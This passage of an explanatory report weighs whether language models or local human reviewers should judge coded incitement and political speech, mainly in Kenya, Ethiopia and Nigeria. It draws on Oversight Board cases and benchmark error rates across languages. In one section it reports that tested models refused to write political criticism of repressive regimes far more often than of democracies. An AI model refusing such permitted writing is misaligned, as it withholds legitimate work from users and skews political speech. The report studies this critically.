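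Both sides could be right. Suppose human reviewers are wrong in 10% of removals in every language, while the models are wrong in 8% of removals in widely used languages and 22% in the rest. If widely used languages account for 95% of removals, the models are wrong in 8.7% of removals overall. That is 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewers make, even though the models are wrong more than twice as often in the less used languages. These numbers are invented, apart from the 13%. Meta could settle the matter by publishing its test results by language, and in March the co-chairs asked it to show how its models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones".

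Appeals are a partial remedy at best. In March Meta promised that people would make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account. In July Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI. Those cases concern whole accounts rather than political posts, but Meta had specifically said that people would decide such appeals.

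### Only people with local knowledge can do it

Much of what a reader needs to know to understand coded speech is never written down. The speech spreads through songs, rallies and voice messages, and its meaning can change within a week. Local residents hear the change as it happens, but a model can learn about it only after someone has written about it, which may be after violence has occurred.

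Local people also have direct evidence about the audience. The Rabat factors include the speaker's standing and the chance that the audience will act, and a resident of Eldoret may know whether young men there follow the senator or laugh at him. A resident who doesn't know can call someone who does. In the drill case, the Oversight Board's experts in the slang read the lyrics correctly, and Meta's staff did not.

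The view also has a moral side, about who bears the risk, which is central to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an essay from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups. In May 2026 Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, which included staff on the integrity teams that deal with hate speech and incitement. APC argues that the absence of such teams can become a matter of public safety in the Global South, though they may look like overhead to the company. It points to Meta's past failures, after which online abuse turned into persecution offline.

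APC's other evidence is weaker. It cites the rise in hate speech on X after Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022 and cut much of its safety staff. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that the use of derogatory terms rose by 58% for gay men and 62% for transgender people. But Musk also loosened the rules and reinstated banned accounts, so the staff cuts alone cannot explain the increase. Counting slurs also measures overt hate speech and would miss coded speech and most incitement.

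Meta staff made a narrower argument to the Guardian. One called human reviewers "kind of essential for making these nuanced decisions". That claim covers human reviewers in general, but local knowledge is more specific. A reviewer who grew up in Mombasa may know little about land disputes in the Rift Valley, and an Amharic speaker in Addis Ababa may hear *Woyane* very differently from a Tigrayan. Meta long sent much of its African moderation to Sama, a contractor in Kenya that critics have called a sweatshop because of how it paid and treated its staff. APC grants that moderation was understaffed and inconsistent before the cuts. Those who want local people to judge therefore have to defend a system that platforms have rarely funded properly.

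They also have to deal with local people who disagree, as Kenyans did about Linturi and black South Africans did about *Dubul' ibhunu*. A reviewer from a place in conflict may also favor one side. Local knowledge can supply a missing fact, but it does not settle these disagreements.

### A model can do it if someone supplies the local context

If local people know the meaning and models can apply a rule quickly, people in Kenya could write the glossary entries and the notes on recent events, and the model could read them together with the post. It would no longer matter whether *kuondoa madoadoa* was common in the model's training text, because the model would be reading a few short documents and applying a written policy to them, which is the sort of work language models do well.

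A reviewer investigating a bad decision could see which documents the model received and find out whether the note was wrong or the model had misused a good one, which they couldn't do with only a classifier's score of 0.83.

In October 2026, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against antisemitism online, gave the Oversight Board the example of an AI-generated Instagram video that shows Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz under the words "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji. "Juice" sounds like "Jews", and the caption is hard to understand without knowing this and seeing the picture. The post celebrates a genocide but doesn't call for action, so it is hate speech but not clearly incitement. CyberWell uses such cases to argue that models must understand context, and it also wants human oversight.

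The juice box is an easy case for this view because one glossary line explains it. Judging *Woyane* would require knowing the writer's side, the date and the town, which no glossary contains. The platform might work out some of these from the account, but guessing a user's ethnicity to judge a political post has its own dangers.

Supplied context can also mislead a model. A model given what the police told Meta in the drill case might well have removed the clip too, along with every similar track. Governments would want to write the notes. An official in Abuja and a trader in Onitsha, in the Igbo south-east, would describe "the language they understand" differently, so whoever wrote the note would largely decide the outcome.

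A model may also fail to notice that it needs context. Software that searches for relevant documents can find the entry for *madoadoa* by matching the word, but it has little to match in "those misbehaving today". Speakers can also drop a word once it appears in a public glossary, as NCIC expects some to do.

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a call for public comments, treats much of this as unsettled. The Board asks how companies can let models analyse context without bias or invented facts, and how well models work in languages with little digital text. It is asking with early, confidential access to Meta's new system.

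### A model may sort posts but should not decide

Incitement depends on who is speaking, to whom and when, and a post contains little of that information. Bikindi's songs were the same recordings before and during the Rwandan genocide, so a model that judged only the lyrics would have given the same answer in 1993 and in April 1994, although the danger was much greater in 1994. On this view, a platform should use models for triage, and a person who can look beyond the post should make the decision.

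Arithmetic supports this. Suppose that 100 of a million posts are incitement, and that a model catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. Even a model this good would flag about 1,000 innocent posts along with the 90, so if it removed everything it flagged, about eleven out of twelve removals would be wrong. If people reviewed the flagged posts instead, they would have about 1,090 to read rather than a million, which would take around 180 hours at ten minutes each.

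A model also tends to repeat its mistakes, whereas tired human reviewers misjudge different posts. If it misjudges a chant, it will do so each time the chant appears, perhaps in the week before an election. Meta's software repeated a bad decision by its staff when it kept removing the drill clip. Restoring an opposition party's slogan a fortnight after the vote does little to remedy the harm.

The co-chairs of the Oversight Board come close to this view. Aswad and colleagues worried about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms" without human rights necessarily at their core. They asked for regular audits and for independent oversight whether people or machines moderate, but they didn't ask for a person behind each decision.

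A later Oversight Board study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), gives some reason to worry about politics in particular. It tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The models refused to write political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The study tested what models will write, not which posts they would remove, and it did not measure hate speech or incitement. A model that avoids criticising a government might still leave up such criticism from users, but this would need to be tested.

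Meta's written rules are still consistent with this view on coded threats, since only its specialised teams may apply the rule on veiled threats. In March, Meta said that people would continue to make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as those on account appeals and reports to the police, but it did not mention veiled threats.

The main objection to human review is delay. A call to drive out neighbours can do its harm in an evening, while the post waits for a team that has lost half its staff. A platform could limit the spread of a flagged post until someone reviews it, but this would also silence an opposition slogan if nobody saw it for three days. Human review also adds little if reviewers see only the same text as the model and have a few seconds to decide.

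### Where the views part

Each view depends on facts that researchers can check, at least in principle.

| View | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models can now do it | Models err no more often than good local reviewers on political posts in languages such as Swahili or Amharic | Much higher error rates in those languages than in English |
| Only people with local knowledge can do it | Local people know things that models don't, and mostly agree on what a post means | Local annotators who often disagree, or models that match them |
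| A model can do it if given the context | Someone has written the missing facts down, and software can find them in time | Little or no gain in accuracy when a model receives them |
| A model may sort but should not decide | The deciding evidence lies outside the post, and reviewers can get at more of it than a model can | Reviewers who do no better than the model with what they have |

Better measurements would not end the argument, because the views also rest on different values, including how much weight to give each kind of mistake. Someone who fears another 2007 will accept the deletion of many harmless posts about laundry to stop one call to expel the neighbours, while someone who remembers Nigeria's seven months without Twitter may worry more about giving anyone a machine that removes political speech. They could want different cut-offs even if they agreed on the error rates, and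 the same person might want a lower cut-off in election week than in a quiet year.

Another question is whose understanding of the words should count, and Judge Lamont and the appeal judges disagreed on it. A company that hires local reviewers, writes a context note or trains a model on past decisions is also deciding this, often without saying so. Accuracy is undefined until someone has made that choice.

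The last question is whether a person should answer for the decision even if a model would be right more often. A judge has to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the ruling. A model can produce reasons too, but it cannot be fired and has no standing in Eldoret. This will not matter to someone who cares only about the number of mistakes, but someone who thinks citizens are owed a responsible human when a company takes down their political speech will want a person to decide, and may accept a few more errors.

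## How often models err on political speech outside the West

Meta does not publish error rates by language, so outsiders depend on tests by academics and others, nearly all of them on hate speech. A model may catch open hatred in Amharic and still miss a coded call to violence in the same language, though it is unlikely to catch the coded call if it misses open hatred.

### One day on Twitter

Researchers usually test moderation models on collections that contain far more hate speech than people normally see. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) instead sampled ordinary traffic, drawing 540,000 original tweets from the 375 million public tweets and retweets posted on a single day in September 2022. The sample covers eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four countries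 where people tweeted mainly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). The study has no separate sample for Swahili, Hausa or Amharic.

Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. They followed Twitter's rules at the time, which protected ethnic and religious groups, among others, but not political parties. An insult to the TPLF would therefore be labelled offensive and an insult to Tigrayans hateful. The label for a tweet about the *Woyane* would depend on how the annotators read the word. Two annotators then marked a hateful tweet as violent if it explicitly called for physical harm or extermination, or made a direct threat. This category is the closest the study comes to incitement, but it leaves out most coded speech. Annotators were told to mark a call to remove a group from public life as non-violent unless it explicitly urged violence.

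Across the eight languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were both hateful and violent. For the two African countries, the supplement lists 59 hateful tweets in Kenya and 51 in Nigeria, out of 30,000 randomly chosen from each, with one violent tweet in each. Kenya had held its election six weeks earlier, so a day in the last week of the campaign might well have produced more.

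The team then ran up to five of the most popular open classifiers for each language, along with Perspective, a Google service that scores text for abuse. No cut-off gave both high precision and high recall in any language. The team compared the classifiers by average precision, which is roughly the mean of the precision measured each time the cut-off is lowered enough to catch one more hateful tweet. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of hateful tweets in the sample, which was 0.002 in Kenya.

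The best classifier scored lowest in the non-European languages, with 0.08 in Arabic and Indonesian and 0.02 in Turkish, compared with 0.31 in French, 0.28 in Spanish and 0.11 in English. In the country samples, scores were not clearly lower for African users writing in English. The best scores were 0.28 for India, 0.10 for Kenya, 0.07 for the United States and 0.05 for Nigeria. The last three are all very low, and the differences between them could be chance because each of those samples had fewer than 60 hateful tweets. The team also tried a classifier built for Nigerian tweets, but Perspective did better on the Nigerian sample, and they found no such classifier for Kenya.

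The team also gave each tweet to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model from November 2025, with a definition of hate speech and an instruction to answer 1 or 0. The model achieved high recall only at very low precision. The prompt may account for some of the false flags, because the team instructed the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators had counted only incitement to violence and direct attacks.

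The classifiers were more useful for ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so Tonneau and colleagues recommend using classifiers for triage and leaving the decision to people.

Twitter removed little of this material. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets in the eight languages were gone, as were six of the 59 from Kenya and four of the 51 from Nigeria, and the users who posted them may have deleted some of those themselves. One violent tweet that stayed up called Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, a cockroach, promised his soldiers graves and ended with an insult to Tutsi. Hutu extremists used "cockroach" for Tutsi in 1994, but a moderator would not have needed to know that to recognise the tweet as violent.

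### What rarity does to precision

The triage example assumed that 100 posts in a million were incitement. We can repeat the calculation with measured shares of hate speech, using the counts from Tonneau and colleagues. The model's rates are still invented: it catches 90% of the posts that break a rule and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Posts | Rule-breaking | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
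|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test set of 1,000, half of it hate speech | 500 | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| A million tweets, rule against hate speech | 2,900 | 2,610 | 9,971 | 21% |
| A million tweets from Kenya, rule against hate speech | 1,967 | 1,770 | 9,980 | 15% |
| A million tweets, rule against violent hate speech | 250 | 225 | 9,998 | 2% |

If a platform removed everything the model flagged under the last of these rules, it would take down about 44 other tweets for each violent one. For half of the removals to be right, the model could wrongly flag at most about one in 4,400 tweets that don't break the rule.

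The same model looks excellent on the balanced test set, with an F1 of 0.94. Precision measured on a balanced test therefore does not carry over to a platform. Recall carries over better. The share of innocent posts that a model flags also carries over better if the innocent posts in the test resemble ordinary ones, but test designers often choose harder ones on purpose.

A larger share of flags is correct in a crisis, when violent tweets are more common. If they became ten times as common in a week of ethnic clashes, about 18% of the flags would be correct. An operator can also run the model on a narrower pool, such as posts from the Rift Valley that contain *madoadoa*, where incitement may be a sizeable share. This lowers recall, because the model would not check calls to violence that use some other phrase.

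### Trained classifiers against prompted models

The widest test in African languages, *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), also measures hate speech, but much of its material is political. It contains tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 languages, and native speakers labelled each one as hateful, abusive or neutral. The team found most of the tweets by searching for hateful or abusive words and similar clues, so hate is far more common in the collection than on Twitter, and makes up 45% of the Amharic tweets.

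The annotators counted attacks on people for their politics as hate. About three-quarters of the hateful tweets in Tigrinya and over half of those in Amharic have a political target. One example in Twi, a Ghanaian language, says that all Ewe members of the NDC, one of Ghana's two main parties, are animals. Under a rule that protects only characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, many of the collection's "hateful" tweets would count only as abuse of opponents, so scores on the collection measure how well models detect a mixture of hate and political abuse.

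Muhammad and colleagues compared classifiers they trained on the collection with language models that received only a prompt. They calculated F1 separately for each of the three labels, on a scale of 0 to 100, and averaged the results. Their best classifier, trained on all 15 languages together, averaged 78. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged about 62 with instructions alone and about 71 when the prompt also contained 20 labelled examples. The best open language model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, stayed below 60 even with examples.

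The averages don't show the large differences on hateful tweets. The scores below are for the hate label alone, from a single run of each system, with 20 examples for GPT-4o.

| Language | Trained classifier, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 91 | 75 |
| Swahili | 88 | 80 |
| Tigrinya | 85 | 64 |
| Oromo | 80 | 73 |
| Zulu | 80 | 68 |
| Kinyarwanda | 79 | 82 |
| Amharic | 78 | 68 |
| Hausa | 73 | 41 |
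| Xhosa | 72 | 38 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 69 | 61 |
| Twi | 60 | 54 |
| Algerian Arabic | 56 | 71 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 49 | 57 |
| Somali | 33 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 12 | 53 |

The classifier did better than GPT-4o in ten languages and worse in five. It hardly learned to recognise hateful Yoruba tweets because the collection has only 150 of them, while GPT-4o didn't depend on those examples. In Tigrinya, where the collection has nearly 3,000 hateful tweets, the classifier did much better than GPT-4o.

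The comparison makes the classifiers look better than they are. Each was tested on tweets that the same team had gathered, with the same search words and the same annotators, as its training data, so it could do well by learning those words. Muhammad and colleagues write that nobody should use models built on the collection to remove posts automatically, because of the high risk of wrongly flagging harmless ones.

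A correct label also doesn't show whether a tweet is dangerous. One of the tweets in Zulu tells dark-skinned people who like foreigners' films not even to think of going to eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban. In a city where mobs have attacked African migrants, this is a veiled threat. The annotators labelled it as hate against an ethnic group, so a model that calls it hateful is marked correct whether or not it recognised the threat. A Nigerian Pidgin tweet that asks "Now that he is dead, do you have your Biafra?" is labelled only as abusive.

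### Coin-toss results on Ethiopian comments

*Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2025) reports much worse results in three of the same languages. The researchers collected comments on TikTok and YouTube videos by Ethiopian public figures who are frequent targets of abuse. Expert annotators sorted the comments into hate and not hate, and the test used 500 of each in Amharic, Tigrinya, Afaan Oromo, English, and English mixed with Ethiopian languages. The researchers gave models from five families (GPT-4o, DeepSeek, LLaMA 3, Mistral and Qwen) a prompt in English and six examples.

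In the three Ethiopian languages, no model was right on more than 54% of comments, when a coin toss would be right on about 50%. The best model in English was right on 90.5%. The two models in the next table made opposite kinds of errors.

| Comments in | GPT-4o, precision | GPT-4o, recall | Mistral 7B, precision | Mistral 7B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89% | 86% | 61% | 100% |
| English mixed with Ethiopian languages | 66% | 15% | 54% | 93% |
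| Amharic | 51% | 21% | 51% | 100% |
| Tigrinya | 46% | 32% | 50% | 96% |
| Afaan Oromo | 56% | 8% | 50% | 90% |

Mistral 7B had the best F1 in all three Ethiopian languages, up to 67 out of 100 in Amharic. But it flagged almost every Amharic comment, and flagging all of them would also score 67 because half are hateful. GPT-4o missed most of the hateful comments, and only about half of the Amharic comments it flagged were hateful. The larger models were no better. LLaMA 3 70B caught 98% of the hateful comments in English but only one of the 500 in Tigrinya. Ibrahim and colleagues ran it only in a compressed form to fit the hardware, which may partly explain the result.

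GPT-4o had an F1 of 64 to 73 for hate on AfriHate's tweets in these languages, but only 15 to 38 on these comments. However, Muhammad and colleagues gave it 20 examples instead of six, counted political attacks as hate, and found many of their tweets using hateful keywords, which makes the hate easier to recognise. Comments under a politician's video may also depend more on what the video showed. The Ethiopian figures are somewhat doubtful too, because the published results repeat identical scores under the names of two different models. Nearly every model also scored at chance, which could be due to bad labels as well as bad models. Together, the two studies still suggest that a model's error rate in Amharic depends heavily on which Amharic posts one tests.

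### Stronger models, same weak languages

These results would matter less if newer models had closed the gap between English and other languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested whether they had, using hate speech and five systems: a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models from 2025. The published test cases they used covered eleven languages, including Arabic, French, Portuguese and English but none from sub-Saharan Africa. Half of the task was to catch hateful statements that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The other half was to leave alone harmless sentences that look hateful, such as a reply that quotes a bigot to reject what he said.

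Sabadin and colleagues compared each system with an individual native speaker, using labels that native speakers had given the same cases when other researchers built the tests. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than the speaker at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had called more than half of the harmless sentences hateful.

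The large version of Qwen3Guard, a guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba, tells hateful sentences from harmless ones better than the small version on average, but hardly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi written in Latin letters. The scores show how often a model ranks a hateful sentence above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is always. The average across nine languages rose from 0.65 for the small version to 0.81 for the large one, but Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and Hindi in Latin letters stayed at 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi. The large version missed 9% of the hateful sentences in English, 12% in French and Portuguese, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi.

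PolyGuard, another guard model, missed far less, but it flagged 61% of the harmless sentences in English and 69% in Arabic. Its developers had trained it on Arabic and Hindi, but it still scored 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi.

Small tests will show some gap between the best and worst language by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system erred 10% of the time in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would still show a gap of about nine points. The gaps they found in how often models missed hate were much larger than chance would explain. The large Qwen3Guard had a gap of 69 points, while chance alone would produce a gap of 24 with these test cases.

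Developers built the guard models to screen requests to chatbots, so a platform that trained a similar model on its own posts might get better results. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston argue that systems should judge what a message does rather than which words it contains. That is roughly what Tuteliq offers, a company that sells software for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin and Harding help run it, and Kingston advises it. They did not test their claim, but they have published the output for every test case, so others can check the figures.

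Sabadin and colleagues report a similar weakness in Southeast Asia. On *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a hate speech test for the region's languages, models were least accurate in Tagalog and did poorly on implied hate.

### Why models get posts wrong

Many errors come from judging a post by its words alone. Tonneau and colleagues inspected the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores and found that 38% were swearing or aggression that did not target anyone's ethnicity, religion or other protected characteristic. Such language is common in political argument. Some words are also insults only in certain places. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, and Muhammad and colleagues found that searches for such words returned mostly harmless Hausa tweets.

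Group names also mislead models. The word list that Sabadin and colleagues tested caught hate speech that had no slurs mainly because the list included words such as "black" and "gay", and those words also caused its false alarms. By the same logic, a system that reacts to "Kikuyu" would flag a census report and miss a post that says only *madoadoa*.

More training examples can fix this for common words. Sabadin and colleagues describe an earlier test in English, in which four models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but recognised only 18% to 40% of the harmless uses of slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. The training data presumably included plenty of friendly swearing and few reclaimed slurs. *Dubul' ibhunu* poses the same problem as the reclaimed slurs, since a model's training data will have included "shoot" in many threats and in few songs.

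Models also misclassify quotation as endorsement. Tonneau and colleagues found that some false alarms were tweets that mentioned hate without expressing it, and the small Qwen3Guard model flagged about two-thirds of the sentences that quoted or referred to hate in order to oppose it. People often quote coded political phrases without endorsing them, because they have to repeat a phrase to explain it. News reports on Senator Linturi's case, the court judgments on "Shoot the Boer" and NCIC's lexicon could all be wrongly flagged.

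Mixed languages and unexpected scripts cause misses. GPT-4o's recall in the Ethiopian test was 86% on comments in plain English and 15% on English mixed with local languages. The word list in Sabadin and colleagues' test flagged nothing in Hindi, because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script and the test sentences are in Latin letters. It therefore wrongly flagged nothing in Hindi either, so a company that reports only wrongful removals should not be trusted on that basis. Mixing languages can also send a post to the wrong system, because software has to identify the language first. Muhammad and colleagues write that Twitter's programming interface supported only two of their 15 languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, and that general tools for identifying languages often fail on African social media posts, so they had to build their own.

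Translating posts into English before moderating them may not prevent these errors. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that read both pictures and text on hateful memes in six languages, including Arabic and Bengali. Every model did better with the original captions than with English versions from Google Translate, with the images left unchanged.

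One of the Arabic memes shows a person looking innocent while a partner complains, roughly, "You made me hate girls." In Arabic this is a harmless exaggeration, much like saying that someone has put you off dating. The model called it hate speech because the literal English translation combines "hate" with a protected group. Translation also hid hatred in Bengali memes, often turning sarcasm into bland statements that the models let pass.

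Bad translation is only part of the problem. Native speakers who checked a sample of the Arabic captions rated the English versions 3.75 out of 4 for preserving the meaning, but the models still did worse with them. A literal English translation of *kuondoa madoadoa*, "removing the spots", would probably score well too, but a model could take it to be about cleaning rather than incitement.

Writing the instructions in the local language does not reliably fix the problem either. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, scored 0.66 on the Arabic memes with English instructions and 0.32 with Arabic instructions. Wang and colleagues found that instructions in the memes' own languages made the model too sensitive to slang and aggressive words, even in harmless or sarcastic memes. Adding one example for each label, chosen by native speakers, raised the Arabic score to 0.72.

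### Tests of incitement and of newer models

None of the results so far gives an error rate for incitement in an African language. Ibrahim and colleagues' annotators recorded whether a hateful comment was an insult, a threat or incitement, but the models only had to classify comments as hate or not hate.

The rarity of violent hateful tweets helps explain the gap. Tonneau and colleagues found one among 30,000 tweets from Kenya. At that rate, a team would have to label about three million tweets to find 100 for testing a model, or 400,000 at the study's average rate. Most of the tweets it found would be explicit, because annotators who didn't know a code would miss it.

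The closest tests come from South Asia. A 2023 shared task, a contest in which research teams build models for the same data, used Bangla YouTube comments about nine violent incidents in Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. *Mavericks at BLP-2023 Task 1* (2023), by one of the competing teams, reports 2,700 training comments, about 15% of them showing direct violence, and 2,016 test comments. That 15% is some 600 times the share of violent hate speech on Twitter, though the definitions differ. For the reasons above, precision would be much lower on ordinary traffic than in this task.

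The categories do not match incitement. *BanglaNLP at BLP-2023 Task 1* (2023), another entry, describes "passive violence" as derogatory language, abuse and slang aimed at people or communities, so the category is mostly insults. But it also includes a comment that murder is bound to follow if votes are stolen, which in an election could be a veiled threat. The example of direct violence calls for a man to be burned to death in public so that nobody else dares to do what he did. Because it does not attack ethnicity or religion, a hate speech test would not count it.

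Later work in Bangla has tried to define more closely what models should detect. For *Mapping Violence* (2024), Tasnim, Sen Gupta and colleagues worked with social scientists, linguists and psychologists to sort 13,000 sentences into four classes of violence and 16 finer types. They found that religious violence was especially common and that further training helped a Bangla language model identify violent comments. *How Effectively Can BERT Models Interpret Context* (2025) uses BERT models, small language models that researchers often turn into classifiers, to study text that incites violence between religious communities. It notes that specialised models for this kind of text are still lacking.

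Virginia Tech (2025) describes research there on inciting posts from X, Gab and WhatsApp. The researchers divided the posts into three kinds: those that provoke people against a target's identity, those that list a group's alleged misdeeds to justify retaliation, and those that call directly for action. Coded speech often belongs to the second kind. For example, a post that only recounts what the *Woyane* did to a town contains no call to action for a model to detect.

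Recent African datasets focus on abuse. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (Gaim, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains 13,717 YouTube comments in Tigrinya, labelled for abusiveness, sentiment and topic. *ALTO* (November 2026) covers online gender-based abuse in African and Levantine settings. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026 in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* and concluded that most tests in use are still designed around English and other well-resourced languages.

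GPT-5.1, now a year old, is the newest general language model in any of these studies, and the newest tested in Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo is GPT-4o, from 2024. Companies have released several stronger generations since, and there seems to be no published test of any of them on hate speech or incitement in an African language. The scores above are therefore a poor guide to how well the best current models read Amharic. Rerunning AfriHate on a newer model would be easy, because Muhammad and colleagues have published the tweets and labels, but the results would be less informative than in 2025, since a newer model may have seen both in training.

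## What platforms have wrongly removed and wrongly left up

Tests on collected posts measure only one step of moderation. On a platform, a reviewer or specialist can still misjudge a post the software has flagged, and the rule they all apply can be wrong. Much of the public evidence about these failures comes from the Oversight Board, which can question Meta about individual posts, and from people who documented what Facebook carried during Ethiopia's war in Tigray.

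### A Kenyan insult on the slur list

In early 2025 Raila Odinga, a former prime minister of Kenya from the Luo community, was running for chairperson of the African Union. Rigathi Gachagua, a Kikuyu whom parliament had removed as deputy president the year before, supported him. A Facebook user posted a picture of Gachagua and wrote that he only wanted to win over the Luo. Someone tagged in the post mockingly replied that Gachagua's explanation was meant for *tugeges* and that the endorsement itself was for an audience outside Kenya.

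Meta's software found the word, removed the comment and put a strike on the commenter's account. The commenter appealed, and a moderator upheld the removal. The commenter then appealed to the Oversight Board, describing the comment as a simple political remark made "in a civil way". In June 2025 the Board asked Meta why the word was on its list. Meta took it off the list in July and restored the comment on 23 July, five months after removing it. The Board overturned the original decision that December.

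Meta had listed the word for its Swahili markets, although it comes from the Kikuyu language. The singular, *kagege*, describes someone so confused that they gape at the world. Meta's regional and policy teams decided that people were using it to attack Kikuyu people for their ethnicity, and recorded its meaning as "retarded Kikuyu". This had some basis, because in the 2022 election Kenyans used the word for Kikuyu voters who they felt had not thought about the consequences of their vote. The Board's experts said that its meaning had since widened to cover anyone who follows a politician blindly, whatever their ethnicity, and that other Kenyan languages have equivalent words.

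In September 2023, four months before Meta listed *tugeges*, Kenya's cohesion commission (NCIC) responded to speculation by saying it had no plans to ban the word as hate speech. In June 2024 it warned Kenyans against using the word for people with different politics, because it "demeans and dehumanizes people". The word is not in the NCIC's lexicon. The public body responsible for policing ethnic hatred therefore considered the word hurtful but did not call it hate speech, a distinction that a slur list cannot record.

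The software and the moderator both followed Meta's rules, as the Board acknowledged. Meta allows people to use a listed slur when they are condemning it, reporting on it, applying it to themselves or using it in an empowering way. Making fun of a politician's supporters fits none of these exceptions. Even a moderator from Gachagua's home town who got the joke would have had to uphold the removal, and so would a language model working from the same list. The error was in the rule itself, since the Board concluded that the word should not have counted as a slur in February 2025, and arguably not in January 2024 either. The Board did not report how many other comments the software removed in the 18 months that the word was listed.

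The post that the commenter was answering shows that word lists can also miss sweeping claims about an ethnic group. According to Meta, its caption also suggested that Luo people were gullible and would vote for whatever benefited Odinga. That claim contained no listed word.

Meta plans to keep running this kind of search in Kenya until the 2027 general elections and then decide whether to stop. The software looks for listed slurs in Swahili markets and removes what it finds. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would mostly stop removing hate speech based on automatic detection alone and would wait for user reports, except in countries in crisis. It had not formally designated Kenya as a crisis, but it kept automatic removal there because campaigning had already begun and Kenyan elections have a history of ethnic violence.

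The Board agreed that Meta should not wait for violence before acting, but warned that automatic removal can also remove political speech, especially around elections. The search also depends on an up-to-date list. Meta began its 2025 audit of its Swahili terms only in July, after the Board's questions had led it to drop *tugeges*.

The Board also asked Meta to warn people before they post something that may break the hate speech rule, so that they can change it. In its reply, updated in February 2026, Meta pointed to a short course that users can take to clear their first strike. Between January and April 2025, more than 7 million Facebook users opened a notice offering the course, and over 80% of those who started it finished it. The course may well help people who broke a rule without knowing it, but in the Kenyan commenter's case Meta had misapplied the rule.

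### Curses and prayers removed as threats

Meta made similar mistakes under its rule on violence and incitement. In July and August 2025 it removed four posts that attacked people in power, and it reversed all four removals after the Oversight Board raised them (Oversight Board, *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities*, 2026).

- **Amharic:** A commenter supported Ethiopia's claim to the Eritrean port of Assab, hoped for peace between the two countries, and wrote that "this Nazi Isaias" should be eliminated. Isaias Afwerki is Eritrea's president, though the decision calls him prime minister.
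- **Urdu:** A user in Pakistan accused officials in the province of Balochistan of selling government jobs, under a photograph of somebody walking barefoot in the desert beside a donkey. The post asked God to damn them.
- **Ukrainian:** A user blamed politicians for deaths in the war with Russia and told them they would be "judged and beaten harshly", by their actions and not their words.
- **Italian:** Performers at an art event had played football with a replica of the head of Francisco Franco, the Spanish dictator. A commenter wanted to see it done again with the "big bald" and to send his admirers to Piazzale Loreto.

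The Urdu case depended on how Meta translated one sentence. Meta first rendered it as a wish that God would "drown those bastards", and later corrected "drown" to "damn". The mistranslation made the post sound more violent, but even in that version the user was praying, not asking other people to drown anyone.

The Italian comment is the only one of the four that is truly coded. A reader has to know that the "big bald" is Mussolini and that partisans put his corpse on display in Piazzale Loreto in April 1945. Meta's specialists knew this and counted the place name as a threat signal because it refers to historical violence. They found no sign that anybody was about to attack Mussolini's admirers, so the context signal was missing. Once applied, the two-signal rule therefore led to the sensible decision to restore the comment.

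Meta's reading of the Amharic comment is more debatable. Meta took "eliminated" to mean removed from office, because people in the region often discuss whether Isaias will go. Someone who wants a neighbouring country's port and its ruler gone could also be hoping for a war. But the commenter also hoped for peace, and someone commenting under a photograph of Ethiopia's prime minister has little power to harm the president of Eritrea. Given the Rabat factors of speaker and likelihood, leaving the comment up seems right under either reading.

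It is not known whether software or people made the first decisions. Meta says only, in *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026), that it removed the posts on initial review and that this was an error. The written rule probably contributed to the error. After earlier cases about an Iranian protest slogan and a threat to a Japanese prime minister, the Board had asked Meta to explain more clearly to users and reviewers when a phrase like "death to" a leader is acceptable. Meta was still working on this in January 2026.

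The Delhi High Court is now considering a claim of a cruder kind of over-removal. The Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of India's main opposition party, alleges that Meta blocked political posts by using the name and pictures of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi, as keywords (Jha, 2026, *Meta opposes Youth Congress petition in Delhi HC*). Meta opposed the petition on 3 December 2026.

### Posts against Tigrayans

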